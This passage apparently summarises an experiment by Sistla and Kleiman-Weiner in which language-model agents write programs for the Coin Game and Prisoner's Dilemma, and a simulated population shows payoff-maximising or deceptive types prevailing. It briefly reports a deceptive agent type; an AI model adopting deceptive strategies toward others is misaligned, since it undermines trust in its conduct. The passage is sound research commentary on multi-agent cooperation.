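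Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established, depending on the starting population.

The experiment shows that language models can write conditionally cooperative programs, but it is weak evidence that they can cooperate by reading code. The agents increasingly relied on tit for tat, which works in a repeated game without access to the opponent's code. They also had ten chances to adapt to each other, whereas two players in a single Hi-Lo game must match the first time.
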